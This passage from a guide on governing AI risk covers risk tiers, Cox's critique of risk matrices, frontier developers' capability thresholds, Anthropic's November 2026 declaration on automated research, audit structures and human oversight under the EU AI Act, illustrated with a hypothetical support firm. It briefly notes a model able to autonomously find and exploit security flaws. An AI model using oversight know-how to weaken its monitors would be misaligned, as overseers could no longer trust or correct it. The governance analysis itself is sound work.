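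| Human oversight | Attendees can edit the summary | An agent can take over, and disconnection goes straight to one | A caseworker reads the file before any rejection |
| Monitoring | A sample twice a year | A weekly sample, daily for disconnection | Every overturned recommendation, and monthly error rates by group |
| Exceptions | Team leader | One director, for at most 30 days | All the directors, and never for the caseworker's review |

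The assistant doesn't fit into one tier, because explaining a disconnection notice is riskier than looking up a parcel. The safe default is to give the whole product the tier of its most dangerous function. The firm can tier the functions separately only as far as its software can tell them apart. If the software misses one in ten conversations about disconnection, the customers in those conversations get the weaker controls.

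The firm also has to assign tiers based on the risk a system would pose without controls. Otherwise, the handover to human agents would reduce the assistant's risk and put it in a lower tier, which would no longer require the handover.

### Risk matrices

Many companies assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The smallest version has two rows and two columns. Suppose the cut-offs are a 10% chance and a loss of €1 million. A risk above both cut-offs rates high, a risk above one of them rates medium, and a risk above neither rates low. Two risks show what can go wrong:

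| | Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 9% | €20 million | Medium | €1.8 million |
| Risk B | 11% | €1.1 million | High | €121,000 |

The firm would deal with B first, although A has about fifteen times the expected loss. The ratings don't reflect how far each risk is from a cut-off, and hardly anyone estimating harm from an AI system can tell 9% from 11%.

The best-known critique is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than a tenth. The matrices also give the same rating to very different risks. In the grid above, a 90% chance of losing €50 million rates no higher than B, though its expected loss is about 370 times B's.

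Cox's most damaging result concerns risks that become less likely as they become more severe. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1 with a cut-off at 0.5, and that all of a firm's risks lie on the line

likelihood = 0.75 − severity.

A risk with a severity of 0.375 and a likelihood of 0.375 rates low, and its expected loss is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 rates medium, but its expected loss is 0.09. Every medium risk on this line has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random. AI products often have roughly this pattern, with many trivial errors and a few severe ones.

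The case for risk matrices is mostly practical. IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, lists among their strengths that they are easy to use, rank risks quickly and allow comparison between different kinds of consequence. The last point has some merit, because the support firm has no reliable way to price a week without heating, and the calculation that put refund errors ahead of disconnections depended on somebody inventing a figure. Colleagues may also learn more from arguing about which column a harm belongs in than from multiplying two guesses. Cox himself asked companies to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them, not to abandon them.

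A matrix is probably good enough for a first sort of fifty systems in an afternoon, but it is a bad way to choose between two risks near a boundary or to divide a budget. The firm can repair the matrix's worst fault by recording the estimates beside each rating and putting any harm above a stated severity in the top tier, however unlikely. If the firm set that severity at €10 million, A would rate high.

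### When people start to rely on a low-tier tool

A well-chosen tier can become wrong even if the software doesn't change. While working on the screener, the support firm lets the city's staff use the meeting summariser for project meetings. A few caseworkers like it so much that they start recording interviews with benefit claimants. Within three months they are deciding claims from the summaries, because nobody has time to read the transcript of a forty-minute interview.

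Say that the summariser leaves out an important fact in 2% of meetings. In a project meeting, this means that someone forgets a task. If it summarises 500 benefit interviews a month at the same error rate, the caseworkers of ten claimants will miss an important fact, such as that a husband has moved out and his income no longer counts. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies describe the same problem in banking, where a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misuse it. For models that a bank considers immaterial, they suggest little more than keeping track of them and watching for conditions that could make them material.

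The change may not make the tool high-risk under the AI Act. The Act classifies systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts some that only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people. The city could argue that a summary is preparatory. The firm should move the tool to tier 3 for interviews whether or not that argument succeeds.

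The next step is less obvious. The firm could block the tool for interviews, which is quick and cheap, but caseworkers with too many files may then turn to a free app on their phones that neither the firm nor the city can monitor. It could also keep the tool and make caseworkers check the relevant parts of the transcript before they reject a claim, but this would use up much of the time the tool saves. I expect most firms would prefer the ban, though the city has more reason to want the transcript checks because it remains responsible for the decisions.

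A firm can't investigate every small tool each month without losing the benefit of having a low tier. It can list the events that oblige it to reconsider:

- A new group of people starts using the system, or a customer joins from a trade where mistakes cost more.
- Staff find a use outside the intended purpose that has become regular.
- The system gains the power to act, or more of it, as when the refund limit rises from €50 to €500.
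- A human check disappears, including when people stop reading the original documents.
- Use grows tenfold.
- The underlying model changes, or its developer reports a new dangerous capability.
- An incident or near miss proves worse than the tier assumed possible.
- The law changes.

Some drift is too gradual to trigger a review, so each tier assignment should also expire after a year unless someone renews it. When an event does trigger a review, the stricter controls should apply immediately and stay in place until the review is over. Otherwise, everyone with a deadline would have a reason to delay the review.

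### Capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Frontier developers' capability thresholds work much like tiers, since a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes *High* capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from *Critical* capability, which could introduce new ones. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy models at either level until it has built sufficient safeguards. For models at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

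Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; separately, a substitute for rare experts in designing new weapons | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: help to experts with new ones, or production without human intervention | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe harm |
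| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High and Critical | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Replacement of all the company's researchers and research engineers, or double the pace of progress | High: like a capable mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Progress substantially faster than historical rates; separately, full automation of any research team at Google working on AI |
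| Other | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Several areas still under research | Harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour |

The row on automated research shows that whether a developer has crossed a threshold can depend on whose definition is used. A developer whose progress had doubled in speed would be past Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's Critical level, which requires roughly a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind gives no number, so its staff have to decide what counts as substantial.

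A developer also has to decide how much evidence puts a model over a threshold. OpenAI assessed earlier models as High for cybersecurity. It first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. After more tests, it designated Astra as Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It did so because it had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a policy requires safeguards only after confirmation, the developer works with the model under weaker controls while the tests continue. If "cannot rule out" is enough, the developer will sometimes apply safeguards it didn't need. That can waste a significant amount of computing power, since OpenAI's new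 monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Constantin also reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 so that it more closely matched the danger the company had in mind. Developers should correct bad definitions as they learn more from improving models. But a company that rewrites a threshold when a model is about to reach it has an interest in the result, so outsiders need to be able to compare the old wording with the new.

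### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how such wording is applied in practice. The company declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

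The words "observe or expect" in the policy make the two statements compatible. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects double the normal rate of progress in AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February, described compressing two years of progress into one, which could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress itself. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two such gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic work alone, the gain would be 3 × 3² = 27-fold. Since 27 = 9^1.5,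 progress would be only one and a half times as fast as normal.

The baseline is harder to fix. Anthropic compares current progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. As AI does more of the research, the last period without its help moves further into the past, and the comparison depends more on argument than on measurement. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August risk report that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025. If that is right, the faster pace of 2025 belongs in the baseline, which makes a doubling harder to reach. If AI helped more than Anthropic thought, the baseline should be slower, and the company may have crossed the threshold earlier.

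The estimates were also uncomfortably close to the threshold. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

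METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had already crossed its threshold. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy that sets different duties for them has the same weakness as a matrix that separates 9% from 11%.

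There is a good case for letting expectations count, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them will act late. Zinner found that Anthropic added to its filing on 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In February, under an older definition of the threshold, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out having crossed it, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it liked. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its February report that the risk was very low.

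But outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. The redactions covered forecasts for future models. The policy also sets no time horizon for "expect", so a company could have declared the threshold met years ago if it was convinced that AI would one day automate research, or delayed by calling every forecast premature.

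The declaration's effect is also hard to determine. Under its policy, Anthropic will pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that it completed a goal matching the commitment on finding ways around safeguards, for its biological-weapons safeguards, on 6 October. It had launched the security projects by April. Starting early was sensible because this work takes months, but it leaves less for the threshold to trigger. The table of thresholds sets no deadline for the remaining work and does not require a pause.

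One duty that the November decision might have triggered is external review. Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that matters for judging the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this same threshold. But the November decision concerned the company's expected pace, and Anthropic had just written that its newest released model fell short of the threshold. The wording leaves open whether any existing model now counts as highly capable.

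The support firm can write a better rule of this kind because its forecasts are simpler. It might move the assistant's health answers to tier 3 if it expects that, within six months, more than 1 conversation in 1,000 will concern medication. Signing a pharmacy chain as a customer would meet that condition before any patient had asked a question. The firm should record the forecast and who made it, so that someone can check it against the conversations six months later.

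## Who decides, who challenges and who checks

A forecast that moves a feature into a higher tier usually delays its release. If the support firm's head of product both makes the forecast and decides whether to act on it, the expected share of medication questions will tend to be just below the higher tier's threshold of 1 in 1,000. The firm can guard against this by giving the proposal, the decision and the later check to different people, and by stating what each of them may not do.

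| Role | At the support firm | Powers | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Operations director | Signs releases that affect disconnection; accepts residual risk within the board's limits | Change those limits, or earn a bonus on the system's sales |
| System owner | Head of product | Proposes releases, signs for ordinary functions, keeps the controls working | Choose the test cases or lower the tier |
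| Independent tester | An engineer from another team | Chooses the test cases and reports the results unedited | Test their own work, or decide on release |
| Risk function | Compliance manager, two days a week as head of risk | Assigns tiers; holds any release that fails a written criterion | Waive a criterion, or run the controls |
| Internal audit | An outside auditor, five days a year | Reads any record, interviews anyone, reports to the board | Design or run the controls |
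| Board | All the directors, one from outside the firm | Sets the risk standard, grants top-tier exceptions, appoints and removes the head of risk | Leave a hold unanswered for more than two working days |

None of these people supervises live conversations, which is the job of the human agents.

The accountable executive should be one person. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, advises AI companies against splitting ultimate responsibility for risk between executives, mainly because doing so can dilute it. A committee can advise the operations director, but if a household loses its heating, the firm should know who signed off the release.

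### Effective challenge

The tester and the head of risk provide effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and standing. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies describe this challenge in SR 26-2 as continuing from a model's development through its monitoring.

Meeting two of the conditions well doesn't compensate for missing the third. Suppose the assistant tells an energy supplier's customer that they have fourteen days to pay, when they have ten. A tester who doesn't know the supplier's rules will mark this fluent answer as correct. One who knows the rules but reports to the head of product may record the error as a minor wording problem. One who knows the rules and reports to someone else may describe the error clearly in an email that nobody answers. The customer could lose their heating in all three cases.

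Expertise and independence often conflict, because the people who understand a system best are usually those who built it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) warns that auditors recruited from technical teams may audit controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. The support firm could have its two engineering teams test each other's products and bar anyone who has changed teams from testing their old product for six months. It doesn't need a separate department for this. According to the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function.

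The challengers' standing is harder to see on an organisation chart, but the firm could count how many of its last twenty releases changed after a challenge. If none did, the challengers probably have no influence, since few teams get twenty releases right.

### The three lines model and internal audit

Many large companies organise these roles using the three lines model. Builders manage the risks of their own products. Overseers, in departments such as risk and compliance, support and challenge the builders. Both groups are part of management. Internal auditors, who have to be independent of management, assess the work of both groups and report to the board.

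The model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it became much more popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% said their organisation used the model. Among financial institutions, the figure was 96%.

At an AI developer, Schuett would treat research leads and product managers as the builders, with the chief technology officer or chief scientist ultimately responsible. A chief risk officer would lead the overseers, and a chief audit executive the auditors. Schuett observes that technical safety teams, which may seem suited to overseeing, rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, and thinks companies should arguably avoid giving them that role. A safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has also built one of the controls, so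 it shouldn't be the only judge of whether that control works.

Boards need auditors because directors from outside the company work part-time and depend on what its executives tell them. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer reports on the level of risk, while the head of audit tells the board how far it can trust that report. The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 shows how much can depend on what a board knows. Members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett doesn't claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

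An auditor can examine a model's behaviour, the technical systems around it, or how the company makes decisions. Auditing decisions is the cheapest because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, but documents may not reflect what the company does. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had failed to patch the known weaknesses that the attackers exploited. At the support firm, an auditor who only read the policy would find the rule that a person can take over a conversation about disconnection within two minutes. A better audit would time the handover in fifty such conversations.

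Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues doubt that this is enough for frontier developers, whose models can change several times between audits. They suggest adding quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, when an incident or a sudden change makes the audit plan out of date. Even these reviews are far too slow to settle a dispute about a release due within days, so the firm can't leave such disputes to its auditor.

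### A launch deadline at the support firm

The sales director has promised the energy supplier a new version of the assistant for Monday. The current version sends questions about disconnection to a human agent. The new one would answer them itself, using the payment deadline in the supplier's database. The head of product proposes the release ten days in advance. The head of risk confirms that disconnection belongs in tier 3, and the tester runs the 1,500 sensitive conversations that the firm requires.

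The assistant gets two of them wrong. The standard allows none, so on Thursday the head of risk puts the release on hold.

The head of product has a reasonable case. Two mistakes in 1,500 is 1 in 750, which is better than the limit of 1 in 500 behind the test. About 400 conversations a month concern disconnection, and the firm assumes that a quarter of the people who get a wrong answer act on it. The expected number of households cut off is therefore

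400 × 1/750 × 1/4 ≈ 0.13 a month,

or 1.6 a year. The handover to human agents already leaves a risk of about 1.2 a year, and it makes customers wait, because no agents work at weekends.

The head of risk replies that the test doesn't show the rate is 1 in 750. With two mistakes in 1,500 conversations, the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 240, which would mean five households a year. To meet the standard, the firm would need about 1,650 more conversations without another mistake. If the true rate is 1 in 750, the chance of that is 11%. More testing would probably not settle the argument, so the firm has to fix the fault or release the new version to fewer customers.

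The operations director can't waive the criterion, but can split the release by client company. The software can always identify which company's website a customer came from, even though it sometimes misclassifies the topic of the conversation. The shops and the bank can therefore have the new version on Monday, once the head of product signs for it, while the energy supplier would keep the old one.

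The head of product still wants the supplier included, and takes the disagreement to the directors on Friday. Disconnection is in tier 3, so an exception needs every director's agreement, including the outside director's. A two-week exception would be defensible, because even at five households a year, the expected harm over two weeks is about 0.2 of a household. The directors refuse the exception because they can pay agents to work the next two weekends instead, which also shortens the wait for customers.

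The firm records the decision on one page, with the test results, both estimates, the head of product's objection in their own words, the directors' reasons, and the date when the directors will review it. If the engineers later find that the two mistakes came from a faulty test, the firm will know that its hold made it miss a promised launch unnecessarily, and can correct the test.

A head of product who expected to lose might instead argue after the test that the two mistakes were harmless, or ask the head of risk's deputy to lift the hold while the head of risk was on holiday. The tester should therefore define what counts as a mistake before the test begins, and only the person who placed a hold, or the directors, should be able to lift it. The head of risk's power should also be limited. If a release meets every written criterion, the head of risk can still object, but the operations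 director decides. Otherwise one cautious person could stop every release without giving a testable reason.

### Arrangements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy, jointly approve each risk report and decide on any development or release plans that follow from it. They then send the report, their decisions and colleagues' criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the policy, the officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear.

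This gives the officer considerable standing but less independence, since one person interprets the rules, applies them and oversees compliance. As checks on this, Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches to someone other than the officer, and has outsiders review about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. The policy also has no rule for settling a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, the situation in which the support firm needed its directors.

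OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power over releases. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the group reviews evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group may well have the expertise for effective challenge, but its standing depends on whether the leaders choose to listen.

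OpenAI has since proposed stronger checks on training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), another member of staff would write a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the argument, and each of them could veto the run. OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice. If it follows them, the head of safety will be able to stop a training run, while the advisory group can still only recommend against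 a release.

Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council when Schuett wrote about internal audit, but Schuett thought the council was mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, appeared to have an internal audit function. But Schuett had found in the earlier paper on the three lines model that internal audit teams at big technology companies often neglected the risks of AI to society.

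The EU Code of Practice requires developers who sign its safety chapter to allocate these responsibilities formally. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must define and document who assesses whether their processes for managing systemic risk work, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose employees or outsiders to make the assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns oversight of systemic risk in the EU to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. For details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The Irish directors' oversight will therefore depend heavily on what the parent company tells them.

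### Shared responsibility, commercial pressure and cost

Critics of the three lines model argue that it gives a false sense of security. Schuett quotes one complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose a careful reviewer working alone misses 40% of unsafe releases. Three equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss only 0.4³, or about 6%. But if each relies on the other two and misses 75%, together they miss 0.75³, or 42%, slightly more than the one careful reviewer. A firm can reduce this problem by giving each reviewer a different question to answer and having one person sign the decision. Bu reports a similar safeguard in OpenAI's training guidelines, under which the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety argument and is judged on this in performance reviews.

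Commercial pressure is harder to remove by design. Banks have often rewarded staff for profit over caution, and the people overseeing those staff were sometimes too close to them or lacked the skills to challenge them. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors. A company can also reorganise its overseers. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A board can protect its overseers by requiring its own approval before management removes their head or breaks up the team. The support firm's directors must approve the removal of the head of oversight, but they also want the firm to make money, so one of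 them comes from outside it.

There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces harm. In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. The model's failure to prevent past banking scandals is only weak evidence against it, because the banks may have implemented it badly. The evidence for internal audit is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The risk may have fallen, or the audits may only have reassured the managers. Other studies Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud, but auditors are much more familiar with fraud than with AI errors such as a chatbot misstating a deadline.

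Because the evidence is so thin, a small firm might reasonably object to the staff time this takes. At the support firm, the head of risk spends about 88 days a year on the role. Testing takes another 36 days if the firm makes twelve releases, and the auditor takes five. The total is about 130 days, or 0.7% of the 17,600 days that its eighty staff work in a year. In a firm of five, the same arrangement would take more than a tenth of all staff time, so the firm would have to test less often and ask an outsider to challenge its decisions.

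A firm can also start by outsourcing its internal audit. The British online bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit work in 2018, later shared it with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Outsourcing is quick to set up and looks independent, but outside auditors know less about how the firm works. Gomez and colleagues add that auditors who also sell consultancy or software have a conflict of interest, so the support firm should buy nothing else from its auditor.

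## Human oversight: what a policy has to specify

The operations director and the head of risk study the assistant's test results before a release. After the release, somebody has to supervise the assistant on ordinary days, when it talks to more than 6,000 customers. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop an AI system. If a policy promises human oversight without specifying those arrangements, it could mean that a caseworker reads every file or that a manager knows how to turn the system off.

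Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, who monitor the system and intervene when it creates a risk. They succeed to the extent that they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, a shop worker who happens to notice a strange answer from the assistant isn't overseeing it, even if the discovery is useful.

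### Approval, intervention and system review

Under *approval*, the system's output takes effect only after a person agrees. For example, a caseworker reads the file and the screener's recommendation before the city rejects a claim for housing benefit. Under *intervention*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a human agent at one of the shops takes over a conversation. In a *system review*, people examine many outputs together and then change the system or restrict its use.

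In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) use the common terms "human in the loop" for roughly what approval means here and "human on the loop" for intervention. They add "human in command" for people who keep final authority over the system. They recommend a human in the loop for high and medium risks and a human on the loop for low ones. In a clinical trial, for example, software might process reports of minor side effects by itself and pass any it can't interpret to a person.

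The choice depends on more than risk. Approval takes time, and Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that the delay can be dangerous in a medical emergency. Approval also deals with one case at a time, so if the screener wrongly rejects claims in minority languages more often than others, a caseworker may find each rejection plausible and never see the pattern. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as their example of something people have to monitor across many decisions. The screener therefore needs both approval and a system review.

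A policy should also state what it expects the overseer to achieve. According to Gaube and colleagues, the least demanding aim is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Detecting errors that the system doesn't flag is harder, and getting better results from the person and the system together than from either alone is harder still. The support firm relies on a handover for questions about disconnection, which the software sends to an agent. An agent who has to spot a wrong refund among hundreds of correct ones has a much harder job, and the firm shouldn't assume that the same rota will work for both tasks.

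### Overseers and users

A user works with a system to get something done, while an overseer looks for the risks it creates. In the playbook for its risk framework, NIST asks organisations to separate the two roles in their policies. Gaube and colleagues treat them as roles that one person can combine, as when a radiologist uses software to read a scan and also corrects its mistakes.

Combining the roles requires fewer staff but can create a conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interviews and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't do both jobs well. The city's caseworkers face a similar conflict if their team leader judges them by the number of files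 they close. The city could give the oversight to somebody else, but the caseworkers know the claimants' circumstances best, so it would probably do better to stop judging them by that number.

The assistant's customers are users and nothing more, so the firm can't count the line under the chat window as oversight.

### What the AI Act and NIST ask for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, puts the main duty on the provider of a high-risk system, who has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The duty will apply to the benefits screener from December 2027 but not to the support assistant.

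The article lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the benefits screener |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Caseworkers know that it often misjudges irregular income, and can see when its rejection rate jumps |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong | Caseworkers record their own view before they see the recommendation |
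| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that of 100 test claims with this score, 80 were ineligible and 20 were not |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | A caseworker can grant a claim that the screener would reject, without asking anyone |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A team leader can switch it off, and caseworkers then process the claims by hand |

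The words "safe state" in the last item matter for a system that people depend on. If someone switched off the screener and nobody worked through the queue of new claims, tenants could lose their homes.

Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven. A stop button is a concrete requirement, but "understand" is vague. The list singles out automation bias, although tiredness and low motivation can also impair a person's judgement. It covers the system's output but not the input. That omission would matter to the city, because if a clerk types a rent of €60 instead of €600, the screener may reject the claim for reasons that look sound.

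For the most sensitive use, remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation is important because two designated overseers may each leave the problem to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they worked through an example from hiring.

As the deployer, the city has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the screener presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight.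 Such a chart doesn't show whether anyone has the time or skill to find a mistake.

NIST's voluntary guidance covers "human-AI configurations", a term it applies to AI systems that a mainly human team treats as members. NIST suggests that an organisation define each person's role, set proficiency standards for operators and overseers, train both groups, and track the arrangement's outcomes. It doesn't specify how proficient an overseer has to be. The support firm could require a reviewer to find at least eight of the ten harmful replies in a test set of fifty, while blocking no more than a few harmless ones.

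### When an overseer can prevent harm

A person can have every ability in Article 14 and still fail to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The example of an agent at the energy supplier who watches the assistant's conversations about overdue bills illustrates each condition.

The agent needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome. A takeover button that works only after the customer has left would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The agent also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. They have to know the real payment deadline, for example, but they don't have to understand the language model. They need *self-control*, which includes being able to keep their attention on the work. If the job is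 so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails even if the agent is conscientious. Finally, they need *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

In the philosophical tradition that Sterz and colleagues draw on, a person who has causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. They therefore summarise their account in a formula:

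effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

An agent who sees the wrong deadline only after the customer has gone could not have prevented the harm, so they aren't responsible for it, even if the policy names them as the overseer. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment didn't measure whether overseers prevented crashes, but it suggests that a firm can't expect them to feel answerable for the result if it gives them no real choice.

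The condition on overseers' intentions has little equivalent in the AI Act, which regulates what people do. A company can influence those intentions through targets, pay and the design of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop an overseer with bad intentions, but argues that good intentions are more likely when the work is motivating.

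Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different amounts of control. But a policy has to specify how many minutes overseers get, which screens they see and whose permission they need.

### One reviewer and 2,000 replies

Suppose the support firm lets the assistant answer written complaints. The assistant drafts 2,000 replies a day, and 20 of them are harmful, for example because they tell a customer it is too late to dispute a bill when it isn't. The policy requires a person to review every reply before the firm sends it.

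One reviewer working an eight-hour day (480 minutes) has about 14 seconds for each of the 2,000 replies, long enough to see that a reply is polite but not to look up the customer's bill. If a proper check takes two minutes, the reviewer can do 240 a day, or 12% of the total. If those are chosen at random, they will include on average 2.4 of the 20 harmful replies. Checking all 2,000 would take 4,000 minutes, which would require nine reviewers.

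The firm can improve on this by choosing which replies the reviewer reads. Software could rank them by topic, by the sum of money involved, and by whether the reply agrees with the customer's account. Say that the 200 highest-ranked replies contain 15 of the 20 harmful ones. The reviewer reads those 200, plus 40 chosen at random from the other 1,800:

| | Harmful replies read | Harmful replies stopped, if the reviewer recognises 80% | Harmful replies sent |
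|---|---|---|---|
| 240 at random | 2.4 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 200 by rank and 40 at random | 15.1 | 12 | 8 |

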